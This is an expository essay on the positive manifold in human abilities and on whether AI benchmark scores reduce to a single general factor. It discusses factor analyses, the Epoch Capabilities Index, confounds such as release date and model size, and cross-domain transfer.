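The first term makes an ability grow and then level off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help it gets from the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.2. A child whose limit is 10 for both reaches 12.5 in both. A child whose limits are 16 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning reaches 18.75 and 13.75. The second child reasons better than the first only because of a larger vocabulary. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across many children, the final abilities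 still correlate at about 0.38.

Van der Maas and colleagues proved that such a system can produce a positive manifold even when the limits are uncorrelated, so no single source of differences is necessary. The links between abilities can be few and weak, which matters because training one ability often does little for others. Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is stable from age three, whereas mutualism implies that correlations should grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

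Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, develops Thomson's idea. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, Thomson assumed that tests sample all elements equally, but Kovacs and Conway think tests draw on some processes much more than others. Mental arithmetic and shape-rotation puzzles require different specific skills, but both require a person to keep information in mind and ignore distractions. Tests overlap mainly in these widely used processes, and the general factor is a statistical result of the overlap.

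This theory comes closer than Thomson's to positing a general ability. If one process, such as working memory, contributed heavily to every test, it would be hard to justify not calling it general intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that working memory could correlate almost perfectly with the general factor. They think that overlap, mutual help and a few central processes probably all contribute, and they combine all three in one model.

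### Whether g is a cause

Psychologists call the general factor in humans g, but they use the letter for two different things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the first component of a set of test scores, a summary that exists wherever the tests correlate positively. Psychological g is a hypothesized single mental capacity that would explain why the scores correlate.

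Van der Maas and colleagues compare the two ideas to temperature and an economic index. Readings from several thermometers correlate across places because one real quantity, temperature, causes them all. An economic index summarises figures that also rise and fall together, but it does not make companies succeed.

Supporters of a causal g point out that it predicts success at school and work, and even health. That shows it is useful, but a summary can predict things too. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck made a better argument, based on very simple tests. If correlations came from shared elements, they argued, complicated tests should be the ones most closely related to g, but some very narrow tests are closely related to it as well. Spearman's test of telling tones apart looks like an early example. Jensen and Eysenck added that repeating digits forwards and backwards, which obviously have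 much in common, often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust, and in any case the findings count against sampling theory, not mutualism.

Nobody has established what a causal g is, and this is the main difficulty for the idea. Krakauer's candidates include mental energy, processing speed and a particular network of brain regions. Test scores alone may never show whether g or mutualism explains the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a simple version of each model implies exactly the same correlations. Better evidence would come from following children over time, or from training one ability and seeing whether others improve.

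Even if g is a cause of test scores, it would explain why some people score higher than others, not how anyone solves a problem. It need not be a part of the brain that does the thinking. Similarly, hours of practice account for much of the difference between chess players, but we learn very little from this about how people choose a move.

### What one test predicts

We can predict a person's score on one test from their score on another without knowing why the tests correlate. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.6, and both have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If someone scores 130 on the first test, 30 points above average, the best prediction for their second score is 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 118. The prediction is closer to the average than the first score because part of the first score came from luck and from skills that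 the second test doesn't need.

The prediction is also uncertain. The standard deviation of the errors is 15 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 12, so if the scores are normally distributed, about 95% of people with 130 on the first test will get between 94 and 142 on the second. About 7% will score below average, compared with half of the population, and 16% will score at least 130 again, compared with about 2%. The first score is informative, but it reduces the typical error only from 15 points to 12. At a correlation of 0.2, the prediction would be 106 and the typical error 14.7, barely less than the error from guessing the average. Ackerman's warning about inferring particular skills from Raven's matrices is reasonable for a correlation that low, but too strong for one of 0.6.

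These calculations apply to a new person from the same population. In Spearman's second group of village children, those who were better at telling tones apart seemed to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39 after he corrected for measurement error. When he also removed the effect of age, the correlation became +0.41. He thought the group was too small for a firm conclusion, but the reversal shows that a correlation can depend on who is in the sample. Similarly, people who are good at arithmetic may also tend to be good at explaining a newspaper article. Adding enough pocket calculators to the sample would make that correlation negative, because they are perfect at arithmetic and cannot explain anything.

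Each explanation of the positive manifold also depends on how human minds are made. Sampling and process overlap require different tests to draw on the same elements, as they probably do in people with similar brains. Mutualism requires abilities that develop together and strengthen one another. A causal g would be a feature of human brains that another kind of mind might lack. Deep Blue's engineers built its one ability, chess, directly, so it had no other ability, such as map reading, that could share elements with its chess or benefit from it. The positive manifold may still occur in other kinds of mind. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, and researchers have found one in AI benchmark scores, but they had to measure it separately in each case.

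## Whether AI benchmark scores reduce to one dimension

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then analysing the scores as psychologists analyse people's test results. Most have found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and that one factor accounts for most of the variation in scores.

However, the models came out over several years and differ enormously in size, and their developers were often trying to raise the same scores that researchers later analysed. Any of these facts could make unrelated abilities look related.

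### What the factor analyses found

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, among 29 language models and 27 tasks. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of reasoning about new problems.

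The number of factors a study finds depends partly on how the researchers count them. A common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor captures more variance than a single test has. Using this rule and a threshold for the total variance explained, Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Parallel analysis instead keeps only factors that are larger than those found in tables of random scores. It tends to find fewer factors in small samples, where random scores can look quite structured.

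Several studies from 2026 used parallel analysis. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests models under uniform conditions. Every benchmark's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that accounted for almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, although parallel analysis allowed up to three. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a single factor even in the scores of 83 models on six kinds of creative task, where it accounted for 81.5% of the variance.

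A factor shared by ten popular benchmarks may not extend to other tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on a pictorial version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, a true correlation of 0.6 could produce a result this low by chance.

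Zhu also used data from Artificial Analysis, covering 96 configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a high or low level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools, and Zhu tested whether they measure anything that academic tests miss. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and these four benchmarks did not form a separate factor. A second factor would have needed an eigenvalue of 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, but the largest candidate reached 0.91.

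A factor too small to pass that test can still be useful. Zhu left out each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily explain, and it was similar for the academic benchmarks. The advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well. So a single number explained most of the variance, and a few more probably improved the predictions slightly.

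The research organisation Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which consider only the order of the models, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The published account gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also first reports a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, then later swaps these figures. The first version is more plausible, but the correlations are high in either case.

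Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variance. The component's largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for some extremely hard mathematics problems. The share may be lower because the tests were more varied, and included video, games and operating a computer. Many scores were also missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models.

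### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores. He then grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

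| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, with some better at deep search and others at broad recall.

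But the last period has only four models. If four models received random scores on four tests, the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because the scores of so few models can vary along only a few dimensions. A share of 64% therefore can't show that the general factor has weakened, or even that these four models have one. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he added models in order of release without dropping the older ones, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%.

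His counts of benchmarks also vary. He reports in the abstract that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks are positive, but in the body he attributes the 28 correlations to six benchmarks, which have only 15 pairs. He seems to have analysed two overlapping sets. The lowest correlation is 0.42 among eight mostly older benchmarks and 0.04 among six major ones, the latter between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. Every correlation is positive in both sets, so both form a positive manifold, though the second barely does.

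Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that the general factor hides specialised abilities. The negative correlations are mostly a result of arithmetic. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others, and with five tests the remaining correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school mathematics and coding (0.53) are more informative.

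### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single dimension of capability and estimates each model's position on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because no single benchmark can compare models over many years. Old models score near zero on new benchmarks, and new models score near 100% on old ones.

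The index borrows its formula from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty well, but is less useful for models far above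 or below it.

Ho and colleagues had to estimate all three quantities together from the scores, because none was known in advance. They started with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A program calculated the scores these values implied, compared them with the real scores, and adjusted the values to reduce the squared errors, repeating this until the fit stopped improving. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

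The gaps are less of a problem because different models took some of the same tests. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one. The program can use their scores on the medium test to determine which model is more capable, then use their other scores to work out how much the easy and hard tests differ in difficulty.

The scores determine the relative positions of models but not the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has also replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The calculation doesn't use release dates or the computing power used in training.

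### What the index cannot show about specialised models

The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index cannot represent a specialist. Suppose a coding test and a mathematics test have the same difficulty and slope. One model scores 50% on both, while another scores 80% on coding and 20% on mathematics. The best-fitting capability value for each model predicts 50% on both tests, so they receive the same ECI. The index would therefore not help a company choose between them for programming work.

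Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not capture capability cleanly, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their index explained 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but the errors in its predictions show some of what it leaves out. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

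Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive an ECI, so some specialised systems, such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo, would not get one. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model could have an ECI of 155 overall but 160 for mathematics.

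People fit the scale even less well than specialised models do. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human test-takers to the index in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups. A version with four abilities predicted missing scores much better than the single-scale version, although the data were too sparse to determine the four abilities without further assumptions.

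### How release dates create correlations

The most obvious reason to doubt the general factor is that newer models are better at almost everything, which could by itself make scores on different tests correlate. Suppose two older models score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on tests of coding and law, and two newer ones score (80, 90) and (90, 80). The correlation across all four models is about 0.95, but within each generation it is −1, because the model that is better at coding is worse at law.

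Across all four models, the average score on each test is 55. The coding scores differ from it by −35, −25, 25 and 35, and the law scores by −25, −35, 35 and 25. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the products gives 3,500. We divide this by the sum of the squared differences, which is 3,700 for each test, to get a correlation of about +0.95. The first principal component would hold 97% of the variance, even though coding and law scores are perfectly negatively correlated within each generation.

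Both correlations are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone who knows only that a model scored 80 on coding can infer it is one of the newer models and will do well at law. But when choosing between the two newer models, they should expect the one that scores higher on coding to score lower on law.

Psychologists would get a similar result if they tested five-year-olds and adults together, because the adults would do better at everything. So although the first component often explains more of the variance in AI models' scores than in people's, we can't conclude from this that the models have a stronger general factor.

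We can estimate the effect by removing the trend over time from each benchmark, which leaves how far each model scores above or below what we would expect for its date. When Krakauer did this for his five core benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Among 89 distinct models, without the extra settings, the share started higher and fell by 24 points.

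Release dates strengthen the general factor, but much of it remains without the release-date trend, so the real models differ from the four in the example. Zhu points out that removing the trend also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. Removing it makes sense for someone choosing between this month's models, but not for someone asking whether a model from 2026 can do more than one from 2023.

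The effect also varies by benchmark. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizon covers models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in much the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

### Model size and shared training

Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for size. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it was closely related to size. When he included size in the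 statistical model and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve, he found three factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for model size. The evidence for this is mixed. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and although his model predicted missing tasks better than a rival based on principal components, the difference could easily have been due to chance. More importantly, if making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, then size is one of the causes of its general ability, not an alternative explanation. His results do show that a factor drawn from models of very different sizes may be of little use for comparing two models of the same size.

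The number of models in such studies can also mislead, because related models are not independent data points. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard and noted that many were modified copies of a few originals. They compared six possible structures and favoured one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

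Language models also learn from much the same text. A model that has absorbed more of it may do better on history, law and biology together, as in Thomson's theory that tests correlate because they draw on the same elements. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) similarly proposes that how well a model predicts internet text largely determines its performance on all kinds of benchmark. If either explanation is right, the general factor is real but depends on how developers currently train models.

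### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics benchmark has it if models score well because they can do mathematics. One threat is contamination, where the questions and answers appear in a model's training data, so the model can repeat memorised answers. Kearns also cites studies in which rewording questions, or just changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically altered scores. According to Zhu, a review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

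Contamination can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks. If a developer's training data contain the answers to many benchmarks, that developer's models will score higher on all of them, and the benchmarks will correlate even if the abilities behind them don't. If the answers to only one benchmark have leaked, its scores will reflect which developers had access to the answers, and it will correlate less with the rest. We therefore can't infer how much contamination there is from the strength of the general factor.

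The correlations also depend on which benchmarks and models researchers choose. Developers know which benchmarks customers look at and try to improve on all of them, and they may leave poor results out of their own reports. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it cannot stop developers from training for particular benchmarks. Researchers also mostly test models built for general use. Adding chess programs and image classifiers, with a zero for every task they couldn't attempt, would lower the correlations, just as adding pocket calculators to a sample of people would.

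### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising it. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work.

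Schools could also show the contingent pattern. A rich school can hire good teachers of both music and mathematics, so results in the two subjects would correlate across schools because of differences in budget, even if learning music did nothing for anyone's mathematics.

The factor analyses cannot distinguish these explanations, because benchmark scores would look much the same under either. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, but language models are closer to the other one. They were trained on fairly unselected text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks without developers working on each task separately.

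The second principal component of Epoch AI's benchmark data gave positive weights to tests of long tasks and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw the list of tests said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

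Anthropic had focused on coding and agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This counts against the strictest version of the deep explanation, in which a developer could not improve one ability without improving the others equally. But the component was only borderline significant, and a general ability could coexist with some specialisation, as it may in people. Epoch AI considers the result only slight evidence for the contingent world.

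A better test would use a task that developers had not prepared for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. They should in a deep world but need not in a contingent one. The pictorial matrices that barely correlated with other benchmarks don't provide this test, because ten models are too few and Raven's puzzles are well known. Outsiders also can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

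Developers do know, or could find out, so they could run a stronger test. They could train two copies of a model identically, except for giving one much more practice at coding, and then compare them on law, medicine and an unfamiliar game. If the extra practice improved all of these, the result would support the deep explanation. If it improved only coding, the correlations between benchmarks would be due more to developers training models for everything at once. A single experiment might not settle the matter, since coding could help with some tasks and not others.

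The two explanations support different predictions about untested tasks. In a deep world, a high score on existing benchmarks is a reason to expect a model to do well at almost anything, but in a contingent world, only at tasks that developers have thought worth the effort. Epoch AI thinks that models could keep improving very broadly even in a contingent world, but only as long as developers could afford each improvement.

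## When success on one task predicts success on another

A correlation between two benchmarks describes a group of models. A hospital that wants to know whether one model can summarise its patient records needs to predict how that model will do on a task nobody has tested it on. A high average on other tests helps somewhat, but one model's results can vary enormously between tests.

### Three results for GPT-6 Astra

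GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In a run with a fixed budget, it solved two of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A single mathematical ability could explain both of Astra's results. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems knew the answers, whereas the Erdős problems were still open. Most mathematicians would probably solve none of the 68 on a similar budget. In the formula behind Epoch's index, a model whose ability is far above one benchmark's difficulty and far below another's will score close to 100% on the first and close to zero on the second. We can therefore learn very little from a nearly perfect score about how a model will do on anything harder.

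ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores came from different harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The lower score came from the standard harness the Foundation uses to compare models from different developers. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

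So a benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, and someone who plans to use Astra with different software can't assume that either score will apply. But the two scores don't show that the harness did the reasoning. We would need to see how a weaker model did with the same software to conclude that.

Astra also had the highest overall score on Epoch's index, but when the models could use tools, it trailed Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. This result doesn't show whether Astra had less knowledge, was worse at searching, or had a worse harness for the exam.

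### Uneven abilities within one test

People's abilities are uneven too, but models can do poorly on a test for different reasons than people do. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models released in 2025 a memory game in which tokens are hidden in boxes. The player opens one box at a time and should avoid boxes that are known to be empty or have already held their tokens. The models could see a record of all their previous moves. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

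Eleven people averaged 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one. Their main difficulty was remembering, while the models struggled to use information already in front of them. We might expect a person who does badly at this game to forget a shopping list, but a model with the same score might remember the list perfectly and misread a photograph of the shelves.

The answer format can also affect a model's score. On 200 symbolic puzzles based on Raven's matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right when it could choose from eight options but only 38.5% when it had to write the answer itself. GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, though a change that small could be due to chance. Some models were also inconsistent on the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy picture version of the memory game, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so one success would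 have been weak evidence that it would succeed again.

Dhar and colleagues found a similar problem with tests that are supposed to measure intelligence. They compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and on practical tasks such as answering questions and finding names in a text. The models that did best on the puzzles were not reliably the best on the other tests. Dhar and colleagues rely on graphs, so it is hard to say how weak the relationship is, and votes may reward a pleasant style as well as ability. Still, the result weakens the case for using puzzle scores to predict everyday usefulness.

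### Time horizons in different domains

Domains can also be compared by a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR developed this measure mainly on software tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies it to other benchmarks. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months.

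Models were much worse at operating a computer through its screen. In an early version of the comparison, their horizon on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, was about 100 times shorter than in other domains. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that people completed about 73% of these tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems completed just over 40%. The same generation of systems could find a fact in a text that would take most people days to read. Someone who knew only that a model could do an hour of programming would have greatly overestimated its ability to do two-minute tasks on a screen.

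These are old results, and computer use has improved since. The gap may also be less permanent than it looks. If two horizons both double every four months and one is 100 times shorter, it is about 6.6 doublings behind, so it would reach the longer one's current level in about 27 months. By then the longer one would have grown too. METR (2026) put the doubling time on its own, mostly software-based tasks at 131 days since 2023, close to the four months in this example. The calculation assumes that both trends continue at the same rate, which there is no general reason to expect.

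A September 2026 version of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes AI capabilities as "jagged" compared with people's. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the human times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor, who lacks the background knowledge an employee picks up on the job.

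### Whether training on one subject helps with others

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. If the training improved performance only in those subjects, high scores in them would be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks.

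In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that had received extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made matching gains elsewhere. In a controlled experiment, they then trained copies of one model only on mathematics, using different methods. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, but those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at general tasks.

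This is a small version of the experiment that could distinguish the "deep" and "contingent" explanations of benchmark scores. The result doesn't fully fit either one. Training on mathematics can improve a model's other abilities, so the abilities are not wholly separate, but the same mathematical problems can help or harm depending on the training method. A mathematics score alone isn't enough to tell which method was used.

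Transfer also depends on the subject being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on six kinds of problem. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved easily with training on other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much more when the training included problems of the same kind. The researchers suggest that the models' original training text already contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, which gave reinforcement learning existing knowledge to draw on. If so, transfer should be weakest for unfamiliar tasks, where we most need to predict performance.

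*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence from a comparison of 15 models. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, were better at quantitative and logical problems, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. The models' factual knowledge depended mostly on their size. This suggests that practice at reasoning carries over to social problems but doesn't supply missing facts. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning practice caused the improvement.

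### What people expect after seeing one answer

Brooks used well-chosen examples to argue that people misjudge machines. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make such judgements in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed participants whether one question had been answered correctly, then asked what result they now expected on another. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, which a program trained on the text of the questions could predict.

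The researchers then compared people's expectations with the models' actual answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. This is because a weak model soon makes an obvious mistake, and people stop relying on it. A stronger model gives several good answers, so people trust it with more questions, including some that look easy to them but that it gets wrong. A model can therefore improve on average while becoming riskier for people who judge it as they would judge a person.

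Two of these researchers later worked on *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same inference that asked models to explain a concept and then use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Across literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, models nearly always defined concepts correctly but often failed to apply them. Teachers can ask pupils for a definition because a pupil who gives a good one can usually use the concept. Exams for people rely on this connection, but a model may pass one without being able to use the concepts it tests.

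Both studies tested models that are now out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and users have had time to learn from the old ones, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Average scores predict poorly partly because they don't show what each question requires. Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales and then estimates a model's ability on the same scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

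The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 could meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs might be level 4 for logic and level 0 for understanding other minds.

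GPT-4o used written descriptions of every level to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases. Their consensus ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with GPT-4o's, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, the researchers look at its success on questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for logic. They plot success against the demand for logic and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. This calculation uses only that model's answers, whereas a general factor changes whenever researchers add or remove other models. The ADeLe Team also points out that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models in a group have, or that none of them has, because that ability causes no differences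 in their scores.

The method also shows why a model can score very differently on benchmarks that share a label such as "reasoning". A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On a mathematics test called OlymMATH, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, which required less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems. The GPQA score was no higher because the test also required a lot of scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found benchmarks throughout their collection that mixed different abilities in this way. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it mostly tested whether a model could find the right details in a long text.

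Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, which would address Lewis's complaint about measures of AI. But the spacing between levels comes from the rule of thumb about how many people could answer, and the researchers have not checked that rule against real populations. Estimates of ability above level 5 are also partly guesswork, because the collection has few questions that hard and the shape of the curve beyond them depends heavily on an assumption that every model fails at level 20. The scales are useful for prediction even with both problems unsolved.

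### A prediction by hand

Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for combining abilities and demands. For each scale, it uses the same curve as Epoch's index, with the slope set to 1:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

One way to combine the chances is to take their geometric mean, which for three scales is the cube root of their product. The full formula uses all 18 scales and the rating for guessing, but three are enough to show how it works.

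The DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, respectively. Suppose a hard Olympiad problem demands 5, 4 and 4.

| Scale | Ability | School problem: demand | Chance | Olympiad problem: demand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% | 5 | 38% |
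| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | 96% | 4 | 57% |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | 99% | 4 | 55% |
| Geometric mean | | | 96% | | 49% |

The formula correctly predicts that the model will do much better on the school problem. If the model's quantitative ability fell to 3 and its other abilities stayed the same, the prediction for the school problem would drop only to 89%, because 3 is still above the demand of 2. If it fell to 1, the prediction would drop to 63%.

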